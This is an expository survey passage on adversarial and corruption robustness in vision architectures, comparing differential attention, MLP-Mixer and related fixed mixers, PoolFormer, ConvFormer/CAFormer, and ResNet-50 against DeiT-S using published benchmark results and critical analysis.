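Differential attention, which comes from language models, is meant to remove irrelevant context by subtraction. It computes two sets of attention weights from separate queries and keys, and gives the output

$$(A_1-\lambda A_2)V.$$

The factor $\lambda$ is learned and usually starts at 0.8. When both maps attend to the same irrelevant patch, that attention cancels out, which seems like it should make the model more robust.

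Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that subtraction can also amplify a change. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two maps with respect to the input, and $\theta$ the angle between them. The squared length of the combined gradient is

$$\|g_1\|^2+\lambda^2\|g_2\|^2-2\lambda\|g_1\|\|g_2\|\cos\theta.$$

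Suppose both gradients have length 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.8. If they point the same way, the combined gradient has length 0.2, so the subtraction suppresses the change. The length is 1.28 if they are at right angles and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposing gradients, because one map should rise where the other falls. They found that opposing gradients were common in their trained networks and dominant in those with a single layer.

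Single-layer vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were easier to attack when they used differential attention instead of ordinary attention. On CIFAR-10, PGD at 1/255 succeeded on 85% of images when $\lambda$ started at 0.8, but on only 41% when it started at 0.5 and 42% when it started at 0.95. The low figure at 0.95 is hard to explain with the formula alone, because opposing gradients should do more harm as $\lambda$ grows.

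Takahashi and colleagues trained models with up to 12 layers and found that in the deeper ones, differential attention became more robust than ordinary attention to attacks of size 1/255, under both PGD and AutoAttack. At 4/255, attacks succeeded on most images with either kind of attention. The researchers argue that each layer cancels some of the noise that the previous one let through, so differential attention overtakes ordinary attention beyond a certain depth.

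The mathematics doesn't support this crossover. It compares $(\alpha K_1)^D$ with $K_2^D$, where $D$ is the depth, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the average per-layer constants for differential and ordinary attention, and $\alpha$ is the average cancellation. If these averages don't change with depth, whichever bound is lower at one layer is lower at every depth. Something about the trained layers must therefore change as the network gets deeper, but the theory doesn't identify what.

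Results for four-layer models on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, also differ from those for deeper models on CIFAR. The table shows the percentage of PGD attacks that succeed, so lower is better.

| Attention | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.7 | 23.1 | 38.6 | 64.9 |
| Differential | 23.6 | 28.2 | 38.7 | 63.2 |

Differential attention did worse here against the smallest changes, where cancellation should help most, and about the same against larger ones. It also did three to five points worse against small adversarial patches.

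Larger pretrained models gave similar but weaker results. CLIP learns to match images with text, and DiffCLIP is a version of it with differential attention. DiffCLIP was easier to attack than CLIP on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, but only slightly easier on ImageNet. The two models were nearly equal against patch attacks on ImageNet.

Takahashi and colleagues also adversarially trained the CIFAR-10 model. Training at an epsilon of 1/255 cut the success rate of attacks at the same epsilon from 85% to 43%, but clean accuracy fell from 87% to 74%. They did not train a model with ordinary attention in the same way, so the disadvantage of subtraction could shrink or disappear after adversarial training.

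## MLP-Mixer: mixing patches with fixed learned weights

Attention weights depend on the image, so an attacker who changes the pixels also changes how the tokens mix. In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) introduced a network that keeps most of the vision transformer's design but mixes tokens with an ordinary MLP, whose trained weights are the same for every image. If self-attention is what makes vision transformers robust, Mixer should be noticeably easier to fool.

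### The Mixer block

Mixer embeds patches as a vision transformer does. Let $X$ be the table of tokens, with one row per patch and one column per channel. Each block computes

$$U = X + W_2\,\sigma(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad Y = U + \sigma(\mathrm{LN}(U)\,W_3)\,W_4.$$

In Mixer-B/16, the base-size model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, $X$ has 196 rows and 768 columns. The first MLP works down each column, which holds one channel's values at all 196 patches. It combines these values into 384 weighted sums, applies GELU ($\sigma$), and turns the result back into 196 values. The second MLP works along each row and is the usual channel processing. After 12 blocks, the network averages the tokens and uses the average to classify the image.

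All 768 channels share $W_1$ and $W_2$, so token mixing needs only 2 × 196 × 384 = 150,528 weights per block. Self-attention at the same width needs about 2.4 million for its query, key, value and output maps. Over 12 blocks, this difference accounts for nearly all of the gap in size between Mixer-B/16 (59 million weights) and ViT-B/16 (86 million).

If patch 20 shows a dog's ear, self-attention can give a large weight to the patch showing the dog's nose, wherever it is. Mixer combines patch 20 with patch 50 using the same weights whether patch 50 shows a nose or grass. The image still affects the mixing somewhat, because layer normalization rescales each token and GELU suppresses negative sums, but the network can't shift weight to patches with matching content.

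Each column of $W_1$ corresponds to one position on the patch grid, so Mixer needs no positional embedding. Tolstikhin and colleagues shuffled the patches of every training image in the same way, and Mixer learned equally well, because $W_1$ can learn its columns in any order. The same shuffle greatly reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy. A vision transformer without positional embeddings can handle a different shuffle for each image, but Mixer can't, because its weights would no longer match the patches.

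### Attacks on models trained on the same data

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) compared publicly available vision transformers, Mixers and ResNets, all with standard training, in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. They attacked the networks with FGSM and 20-step PGD at epsilons from 0.1/255 to 3/255. They also used CW and DeepFool to search for the smallest change that fools each network. DeepFool repeatedly treats the decision boundaries as flat and steps towards the nearest one.

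The table gives attack success rates in percent, where lower is better. These rates include images that the network already misclassified before the attack. The clean column instead gives accuracy, and the last two columns give the average length of the change each attack needed, so higher is better in those three. Some of the vision transformers were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a set of 14 million images.

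| Model | Training data | Clean | PGD 0.3/255 | PGD 0.5/255 | PGD 1/255 | FGSM 1/255 | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 21K, then 1K | 90.7 | 63.6 | 86.5 | 97.5 | 66.3 | 0.468 | 0.425 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1K | 85.6 | 68.3 | 87.1 | 96.8 | 83.4 | 0.408 | 0.308 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1K | 86.2 | 63.4 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 69.3 | 0.375 | 0.339 |
| ViT-L/16 | 21K, then 1K | 89.3 | 60.1 | 80.9 | 95.8 | 57.9 | 0.459 | 0.548 |
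| ViT-L/16 | 1K | 79.2 | 77.0 | 90.6 | 97.1 | 70.3 | 0.335 | 0.261 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 1K | 80.0 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 92.1 | 61.6 | 0.297 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-50 | 1K | 93.0 | 86.3 | 97.9 | 99.5 | 89.4 | 0.371 | 0.287 |

Benz and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are the most robust, with Mixers generally between them and convolutional networks. But among models trained only on ImageNet-1K, Mixer resists PGD better than the vision transformer at both model sizes, with almost the same clean accuracy. At an epsilon of 0.3/255, PGD succeeds on 63.4% of images for Mixer-B/16 and 68.3% for ViT-B/16. At 1/255, it succeeds on nearly every image for both, so the comparison means little.

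Most of the vision transformer's apparent advantage comes from the larger training set. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowers the attack success rate against ViT-L/16 at 0.3/255 by 17 points, which is more than the difference between Mixer and either vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K. Even with this pretraining, ViT-B/16 only ties with Mixer-B/16 at 0.3/255 and does worse at 0.5/255. Benz and colleagues did not test the Mixers pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

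On ImageNet-1K models, CW needs larger changes to fool the vision transformers, while DeepFool needs larger changes to fool the Mixers. Neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest change that works, so each average is an upper limit on that change, and the smaller of the two averages is the better estimate. By this estimate, Mixer is slightly more robust than the vision transformer, with 0.339 against 0.308 at base size and 0.297 against 0.261 at large size.

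This is only weak evidence for fixed mixing weights. Mixer classifies the average of its tokens instead of a class token, a change that nearly doubled DeiT-Ti's accuracy under PGD. The training recipes may also differ. *RobustART* (2021) trained both designs under one recipe, with and without adversarial training, and found a small lead for ViT-B/16 after standard training. Mixer's loss also seems more curved, since its accuracy at 1/255 falls from 30.7% under FGSM to 3.8% under PGD, while that of the ImageNet-1K ViT-B/16 falls from 16.6% to 3.2%. AutoAttack might therefore reduce Mixer's lead.

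*Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* (2024) reports that small Mixers with two, four or eight blocks keep only 9% to 13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an epsilon of 2/255. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025), a Mixer pretrained on ImageNet, with only a new classification head trained on CIFAR-10, falls to 0% at the same epsilon. Fixed mixing weights therefore don't protect a network with standard training.

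Both Mixers are still much harder to attack than ResNet-50 at 0.3/255, even though they have no self-attention. Benz and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be fragile because they respond to a pattern wherever it appears. They trained three small networks to distinguish an image with a vertical stripe in the centre from one with a horizontal stripe. The CW attack needed a change of length 12.6 to fool the convolutional network, 25.1 to fool the fully connected network and 27.8 to fool the vision transformer.

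The attack drew repeated stripes across the image to fool the convolutional network, but mainly a single central stripe to fool the fully connected one. This fits the explanation, but two images aren't enough to establish what happens on ImageNet. Adding convolutions to DeiT-Ti's MLPs made the model more robust, so convolution doesn't always reduce robustness.

Attacks that only query the network give mixed results. Benz and colleagues ran these attacks on 100 images, and all their vision transformers had been trained on ImageNet-21K. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class, needed an average change of length 3.98 for ViT-B/16, 1.97 for Mixer-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. The Bandits attack, which estimates gradients from up to 10,000 queries, succeeded on 91% of images for ViT-B/16, 41% for Mixer-B/16 and 94% for ResNet-50. The low rate for Mixer-B/16 is hard to explain,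 because the same attack succeeded on 87% of images for Mixer-L/16.

### Other fixed mixers, and corrupted images

*Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021) describes ResMLP, which simplifies Mixer by mixing tokens with one linear layer instead of two and replacing layer normalization with a learned scale and shift. *Global Filter Networks for Image Classification* (2021) introduced GFNet, which takes a Fourier transform of the token grid, multiplies each frequency by a learned number, and transforms the result back. This is equivalent to a convolution with a filter as large as the grid. Both networks use the same mixing weights for every image.

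The GFNet paper compares them with DeiT-S and ResNet-50. The DeiT-S figures match those of Mao and colleagues, so epsilon is probably 1/255. The FGSM and PGD columns show accuracy.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.1 | 12.2 | 0.9 | 76.7 |
| ResMLP-12 | 15 | 76.6 | 23.9 | 8.5 | 66.0 |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 79.8 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
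| GFNet-S | 25 | 80.1 | 42.6 | 21.0 | 53.8 |

ResMLP-12 is much more robust than ResNet-50 at nearly the same clean accuracy, but it seems less robust than a DeiT of the same clean accuracy would be. Its clean accuracy lies between those of DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S. Interpolating linearly between the two at ResMLP-12's clean accuracy gives about 12% accuracy under PGD and an mCE of 62, both better than ResMLP-12's scores.

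GFNet-S matches or beats DeiT-S on all measures in the table, so a network can reach DeiT's robustness to corruptions and these weak attacks without weights that depend on the image. DeiT-S does better on the unusual photographs of ImageNet-A, with 18.9% accuracy against 14.3% for GFNet-S.

Mixer itself handles corruption less well. Benz and colleagues report an mCE of 67.4 for Mixer-B/16 and 75.8 for Mixer-L/16, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50. *CycleMLP* (2021) reports 78.8 for a Mixer of unstated size. The network introduced in that paper, CycleMLP-S, mixes each token with others along short stretches of its row and column. It scores 53.7, slightly better than DeiT-S.

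CycleMLP and GFNet apply the same mixing rule at every position, whereas Mixer and ResMLP learn separate weights for each position. Position-specific weights may therefore matter more for corruption robustness than the lack of attention. These weights could make overfitting easier, and Tolstikhin and colleagues found that Mixer-B/16 overfits more than ViT-B/16. When trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K, the two models reached very similar training losses, but Mixer's clean accuracy was 76.4%, three points lower than ViT's. The four networks also differ in size and other details, so this explanation needs a controlled test.

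Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, tested twenty pretrained models and concluded that vision transformers are inherently more robust to corruption than ResNet-50 and Mixer. They used their own corruption error, based on two of the five severities and not divided by AlexNet's error. The most useful comparison is between Mixer-B and DeiT-Ti, which have similar clean accuracy (72.5% and 71.9%). Mixer-B has a higher corruption error than DeiT-Ti (65.5 and 60.1), even though it has about twelve times as many weights. However, the comparison may be unfair to Mixer. Mixer-B's clean accuracy is four points lower here than in Benz and colleagues' tests, possibly because the two groups prepared the images differently.

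Morrison and colleagues also tested the models on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 36.9% of Mixer-B's and 29.4% of DeiT-Ti's matched the shape. Mixer-B relied more on shape but was less robust to corruption, so a preference for shape can't explain DeiT-Ti's greater robustness.

### Attacks made on a different network

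An attacker who can't access a network may create adversarial images on another network and hope they transfer. Benz and colleagues tested this with seven steps of FGSM and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows the percentage of images each target misclassified. The vision transformers in this test were trained on ImageNet-21K.

| Source of the attack | ViT-L/16 | Mixer-L/16 | ResNet-18 |
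|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 10.7 | 20.0 | 16.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.7 | 50.5 | 40.9 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 25.3 | 89.1 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.6 | 34.5 | 80.6 |

Attacks transfer best between models of the same family. Across families, attacks made on a vision transformer affect Mixer more than attacks made on a ResNet do. *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) also finds that attacks made on vision transformers fool MLP networks much more often than convolutional ones, and attributes this to the feed-forward layers that transformers and MLP networks share. Two networks can therefore have similar weaknesses even when their token mixers differ.

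Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, tested more MLP networks, including gMLP, which multiplies some features by a fixed learned mixture of others from across the grid. Basic attacks made on ResNet-50 at 8/255 succeeded against Mixer-B on 8.8% of images, ResMLP on 7.9% and gMLP on 7.1%, compared with 3.8% to 5.0% for four vision transformers. One of the four, DeiT-B, was trained only on ImageNet-1K, so extra training data doesn't explain the whole difference.

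Wu and Luo reason that attacks made on convolutional networks transfer poorly because those attacks don't account for long-range connections. Rearranging values in the source network's feature maps raised the attacks' success rate to about 25% on vision transformers and 31% on MLP networks. But exchanging neighbouring values worked better than shuffling them across the whole map, which is surprising if the attacks lacked long-range connections. The two versions also had different settings, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Wu and Luo's explanation is right.

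In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability of MLP-Mixer*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022) created attacks on Mixers and tested them on other networks. PGD attacks created on Mixer-B/16 fooled ResMLP-36 on 18.5% of images, ViT-B/16 on 9.6% and ResNet-50 on 2.6%. Randomly hiding part of each Mixer layer's input while creating the attack raised these rates to 33.7%, 11.1% and 14.6%. Ordinary attacks seem to fit the source Mixer too closely, so low transfer rates are partly due to the attack method.

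### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image. Benz and colleagues created one on each network, limited to 10/255, and tested it on all the others. The table gives the percentage of images each target misclassified. The last column is for the same test with a separate attack for each image, limited to 16/255.

| Target | Clean images | Universal, made on the target | Universal, made on ResNet-50 | Image-specific, made on ResNet-50 |
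|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 9.3 | 93.9 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 10.7 | 84.8 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 13.8 | 98.6 | 95.4 | 28.4 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 20.0 | 98.9 | 95.6 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 16.3 | 93.7 | 63.4 | 80.6 |

When the attacker has access to the target, Mixer-B/16 is somewhat more vulnerable than the others. A universal perturbation computed on the target network itself causes errors on 98.6% of images for Mixer-B/16, 93.9% for ViT-B/16 and 91.9% for ResNet-50. The difference is much larger when the perturbation comes from another network. Benz and colleagues call Mixer extremely vulnerable to universal perturbations and write that they have no clear explanation for this.

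One conjecture is that fixed mixing weights let the same perturbation have nearly the same effect on every image. If $\Delta$ is the change that the perturbation makes to the tokens, and we ignore layer normalization, Mixer's first mixing step computes

$$W_1(X+\Delta)=W_1X+W_1\Delta.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the image, so an attacker can choose a pattern that $W_1$ amplifies and get the same shift for every image. All the channels share $W_1$, so the same spatial pattern works in each of them. With self-attention, the weights that move $\Delta$ between tokens depend on the image, so a pattern that reaches the right tokens in one image may not reach them in another.

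*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) found that, as expected, an attention model was more robust than a convolutional one, which uses fixed weights like Mixer. Its universal perturbations, also limited to 10/255, changed the prediction on 83.5% of images for DeiT-S and 96.4% for ResNet-50. The paper proposes that universal perturbations exist because a trained network makes the final features of images in the same class almost identical, so one perturbation can shift them all. This could apply to any of these architectures and doesn't explain why Mixer would be worse. The paper did not test a Mixer.

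The conjecture also can't explain why a universal perturbation designed for ResNet-50 fools Mixer-B/16 on 95.4% of images, since it wasn't tuned to Mixer's weights. Image-specific attacks from the same ResNet-50 fool Mixer on only 28.4% of images, even though they are allowed larger perturbations, while ResNet-18 and both vision transformers are more vulnerable to the image-specific attacks. The universal perturbations from all six networks outside the Mixer family also give almost the same error rate on both Mixers, between 95.3% and 96.0%. Such uniform results could come from a mistake in preparing the images for Mixer.

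Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on Mixer or extended it to ResMLP or gMLP. Prompted by the finding, *MLP Architectures for Vision-and-Language Modeling* (2021) compared MLPs and transformers on difficult questions about images. The gap between them did not widen, but the tests did not include universal perturbations. A simple check would be to add random noise of the same size to Mixer's input. If noise also caused errors on about 95% of images, the transfer results would not be evidence of anything specific to universal perturbations.

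## Replacing attention with pooling or convolution

Mixer still connects every patch with every other through learned weights. Yu and colleagues treated the token mixer as a replaceable part of the transformer block and tried much simpler operations in its place: average pooling, a fixed random matrix, and no mixing at all. Their results show what the rest of the network can do without attention, but they measured clean accuracy, not robustness. Later studies tested the robustness of networks that use convolution instead of attention, and they disagree about what attention contributes.

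### PoolFormer

PoolFormer replaces attention with an average over each token's immediate neighbourhood. For token $i$, the mixer computes

$$\mathrm{Pool}(X)_i = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j\in N(i)} X_j - X_i,$$

where $N(i)$ is the 3 by 3 square of tokens centred on $i$. The block then adds this output to the token. Subtracting $X_i$ stops the residual connection from counting the token twice, so without normalization the result would be exactly the neighbourhood average.

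PoolFormer's layout also differs from DeiT's. Its four stages use grids of 56 by 56, 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 tokens, with more features per token in later stages. The smallest version, PoolFormer-S12, has 12 blocks. Yu and colleagues changed PoolFormer-S12's mixer and trained each variant on ImageNet-1K.

| Token mixer | Learned weights (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 74.3 |
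| Fixed random matrix | 11.9 | 75.8 |
| Average pooling | 11.9 | 77.2 |
| Depthwise convolution | 11.9 | 78.1 |
| Pooling, then a learned linear layer across positions in the last two stages | 12.2 | 77.9 |
| Pooling, then attention in the last two stages | 16.5 | 81.0 |

The random matrix gives each token something close to an average of the whole grid. Its entries start as random numbers between 0 and 1, and softmax turns each row into weights, so no weight in a row can be more than about 2.7 times another.

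Yu and colleagues conclude that the general structure of the block, which they call MetaFormer, matters more for accuracy than the choice of mixer. Removing the mixer lowers accuracy by only 2.9 points, while removing the channel MLP reduces it to 5.7% and removing the residual connections reduces it to 0.1%. But attention still helps. The version with attention in its last two stages reaches 81.0%, compared with 80.3% for PoolFormer-S24, which uses only pooling and has 21 million weights.

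### How positions share information without a mixer

The network with no token mixer still combines information from different positions. Its first embedding layer takes in overlapping squares of 7 by 7 pixels, spaced four pixels apart. Between stages, another embedding layer combines squares of 3 by 3 tokens and halves the grid's width and height. Each token therefore depends on a square of the image that is 7 pixels wide in the first stage and 15, 31 and 63 pixels wide in the next three. A 63-pixel square covers about 8% of the image. With pooling in every block, the square would be 431 pixels wide, which is wider than the image.

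PoolFormer's normalization also connects tokens, though more weakly. It computes one mean and one variance over all tokens and features, so a change in one corner of the image slightly rescales every other token. Replacing it with ordinary layer normalization, which treats each token separately, lowered PoolFormer-S12's accuracy by 0.7 points.

The classifier then averages the 49 final tokens. If we ignore the last normalization and write $w$ for the classifier's weights for one class, the score for that class is

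$$w\cdot\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} z_i=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} w\cdot z_i.$$

Each token in effect produces a class prediction from its own part of the image, and the network averages these predictions. This is enough to classify many ImageNet photographs correctly.

*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si et al., 2022) tested how much this depends on the overlapping embeddings by removing the mixer from a network with DeiT-S's layout, which keeps one grid throughout. Accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 79.8% for DeiT-S. Adding four convolutional layers at the input raised it to 75.4%, so mixing near the pixels recovered 7.2 of the 11.6 lost points. Removing attention from a network with overlapping embeddings therefore removes only part of its token mixing.

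### The missing attacks on PoolFormer

Tests of PoolFormer under strong adversarial attacks are hard to find. The original PoolFormer experiments covered classification, object detection and segmentation on clean images. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* includes no adversarial attacks, and its results for corrupted and unfamiliar images leave out the networks with pooling, random mixing or no mixing.

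Studies that do use AutoAttack have tested other designs. Cheng, Duan and colleagues (2023) name PoolFormer in *RBFormer* as an example of a network without attention, but the comparison on their poster uses Mixer and attention-free versions of Swin and other transformers. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) plots AutoAttack results for adversarially trained models from the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT, XCiT and Swin families.

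PoolFormer's mixer can enlarge a change in its input by at most a third, while attention has no such limit over all possible inputs. If we ignore the edges of the grid, averaging over a 3 by 3 square multiplies each spatial frequency by a factor between −1/3 and 1, and subtracting the token itself shifts that range to between −4/3 and 0. But the attention designs with finite Lipschitz constants did worse than ordinary attention under attack, so a limit of this kind is a poor basis for predicting PoolFormer's robustness.

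### ConvFormer and CAFormer

*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* allows a comparison of convolution and attention on corrupted and unfamiliar images. ConvFormer uses convolution as its token mixer in all four stages. Each block widens the tokens, applies a 7 by 7 depthwise convolution, and narrows them again. CAFormer has the same number of blocks and the same widths, but uses ordinary self-attention in the last two stages, where the token grids are 14 by 14 and 7 by 7.

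The table shows results after training on ImageNet-1K alone. All figures except weights and mCE are percentages.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | mCE | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFormer-S18 | 27 | 83.0 | 51.7 | 25.3 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
| CAFormer-S18 | 26 | 83.6 | 47.4 | 33.5 | 48.7 | 36.6 |
| ConvFormer-S36 | 40 | 84.1 | 47.1 | 33.2 | 50.8 | 38.4 |
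| CAFormer-S36 | 39 | 84.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 51.7 | 39.5 |
| ConvFormer-M36 | 57 | 84.5 | 46.5 | 37.6 | 51.0 | 39.2 |
| CAFormer-M36 | 56 | 85.2 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 51.7 | 39.6 |
| ConvFormer-B36 | 100 | 84.8 | 46.3 | 40.1 | 51.1 | 39.5 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 99 | 85.5 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 53.9 | 42.5 |

At equal size, CAFormer's mCE is 2.4 to 4.3 points lower and its accuracy on ImageNet-A is about 8 points higher. Its leads on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are small except in the largest model. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowers the error of both designs, but CAFormer's mCE remains 2.5 to 3.2 points lower.

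Part of this lead comes from CAFormer's higher clean accuracy. CAFormer-S36 and ConvFormer-M36 both score 84.5% on clean images, although CAFormer-S36 has about two thirds as many weights. CAFormer-S36 is still ahead on all four test sets, by 1.8 points in mCE, 3.3 on ImageNet-A and less than one point on the other two. This is roughly half the lead between models of equal size.

After further training on larger images (384 by 384 pixels), CAFormer's lead over ConvFormer on corruptions grows to between 4.9 and 6.7 points of mCE. Attention's wider reach may explain this. The grid in the third stage grows from 14 by 14 to 24 by 24 tokens, and attention still covers all of it, while ConvFormer's filters still cover 7 by 7 tokens.

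Attention is sufficient for a gain in robustness if adding it to a network produces that gain, and necessary for a given level of robustness if no network can reach that level without it. The CAFormer comparison comes close to showing that attention is sufficient for a gain on corrupted images and ImageNet-A, but the CAFormers and ConvFormers weren't trained identically. CAFormer lost some accuracy with ConvFormer's optimizer at a large batch size, so Yu, Si and their co-authors trained it with a different optimizer and a higher learning rate. The three larger CAFormers also used classifier dropout, which randomly disables features during training, while the ConvFormers did not.

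Even with identical training, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of attention's wider reach from the effect of its image-dependent weights. Testing a convolution as wide as the grid would help separate the two. The comparison also doesn't apply to attention on fine grids, because CAFormer's first two stages use convolution.

### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S under attack

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which are similar in size, for 100 epochs each. ResNet-50 reached 76.9% clean accuracy and DeiT-S reached 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with an epsilon of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. With an epsilon of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

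With standard training, the transformer has a small advantage against tiny changes and none at the epsilon that ImageNet studies commonly use. That advantage may not come from the architecture, because DeiT-S was trained with strong data augmentation and ResNet-50 was not.

Adversarial training at 4/255 was harder to set up for DeiT-S. When trained with its usual augmentation from the start, the model reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Bai and colleagues reasoned that heavily augmented images were too difficult to learn from when attacks were added, so they increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs. Accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%.

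ResNet-50 initially did worse than DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues then replaced its ReLU activation function with GELU, which DeiT uses. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU has a similar shape, but its slope changes smoothly. The table shows accuracy in percent, with all attacks at 4/255.

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
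|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

Changing the activation function alone closed a nine-point gap under AutoAttack, so a network without self-attention can match the adversarial robustness of DeiT-S. Attention may still contribute to DeiT-S's robustness, because the networks differ in many other ways that could offset its effect.

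DeiT-S and ResNet-50 were also trained with different recipes, because DeiT's optimizer made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse and strong augmentation made it unstable. When DeiT-S used ResNet-50's recipe, its accuracy under 100-step PGD dropped to 31.9%, compared with 40.3% for ResNet-50 with GELU, so the two networks are equally robust only when each uses the recipe that suits it.

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S also differ in robustness to kinds of attack that their training didn't include. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) tested Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained networks on 1,000 images with AutoAttack. Against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, ResNet-50 scored 36.7% and DeiT-S 35.6%. When the attack instead limited the overall length of the change to 2, ResNet-50 scored 15.4% and DeiT-S 40.1%. Under a limit of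 75 on the sum of all the changes, ResNet-50 scored 3.1% and DeiT-S 21.5%.

Croce and Hein found that the input layer could account for most of this apparent advantage of attention. They replaced ResNet-50's overlapping input filters with separate patches, as in a vision transformer, and trained the network adversarially for 16 epochs. Accuracy under the limit on overall length rose from 16.7% to 35.4%, while accuracy at 4/255 hardly changed (28.1% to 27.4%). They suggest that separate patches reduce the number of dimensions an attacker can exploit, so robustness to one kind of change would carry over better to another.

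In Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained vision transformer, however, replacing separate patches with convolutional layers raised accuracy under the same kind of attack by 13 points. The effect of the input layer seems to depend on the network that follows it.

The effect of GELU also varies. In Croce and Hein's short training runs, GELU alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255 by only 1.5 points, but it added 6 points once the network had separate patches. Bai and colleagues' nine-point gain may therefore be specific to their training recipe.

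Training explains why DeiT-S withstood the Texture Patch Attack better than ResNet-50. The attack pastes up to four textured patches onto an image, covering at most 10% of it. After standard training, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 47.7% under the attack, and ResNet-50 had 19.7%. Bai and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, and its accuracy rose to 49.1%. When they also trained it with random distortions, its accuracy reached 52.4%.

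A standard ResNet-50 and a standard DeiT-S both fail under a stronger patch attack. Croce and Hein optimized a single 16 by 16 patch and tried many positions for it, which reduced accuracy to 1.2% for the ResNet-50 and 0% for the DeiT-S.

### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on unfamiliar images

Changing how ResNet-50 was trained didn't close its gap with DeiT on corrupted and unfamiliar images. Bai and colleagues first trained ResNet-50 with DeiT's recipe, then searched for a better one by changing the learning rate schedule, the optimizer and the augmentation in turn. The best recipe kept ResNet-50's usual optimizer and added random distortions and Mixup, which blends pairs of images. The mCE figures in this table use Bai and colleagues' scale, which is lower than the one used for ConvFormer and CAFormer, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

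| Network | Clean | ImageNet-A | mCE | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT's recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

The best recipe for ResNet-50 closes more than half of its mCE gap with DeiT-S, although it slightly lowers clean accuracy. If these mCE figures are plain average errors, ResNet-50 with this recipe keeps 63% of its clean accuracy under corruption and DeiT-S keeps 68%, so DeiT-S stays ahead after correcting for clean accuracy.

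DeiT-S is also more robust than larger convolutional networks. ResNet-101 has twice as many weights and, after 300 epochs, nearly the same clean accuracy (80.2% against 79.9% for DeiT-S). DeiT-S leads by 3.0 points in mCE and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet, but by only 1.6 on ImageNet-A.

Bai and colleagues also tried to transfer robustness through distillation, which trains a student network to match a teacher's outputs. A ResNet-50 distilled from DeiT-S had an mCE of 54.2, much worse than its teacher's 48.0, while a DeiT-S distilled from ResNet-50 had an mCE of 49.3, much better than its teacher's 55.6. Robustness on these tests therefore depended far more on the student's architecture than on the teacher.

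To find out which part of the architecture was responsible, Bai and colleagues built a hybrid that passes an image through most of a ResNet-18 and feeds the result into a small DeiT. The hybrid has about 21 million weights, close to both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, and all three networks used DeiT's training recipe. It scored 1.1 points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points higher on Stylized-ImageNet, but still scored below DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues credit the improvement to "self-attention-like architectures".

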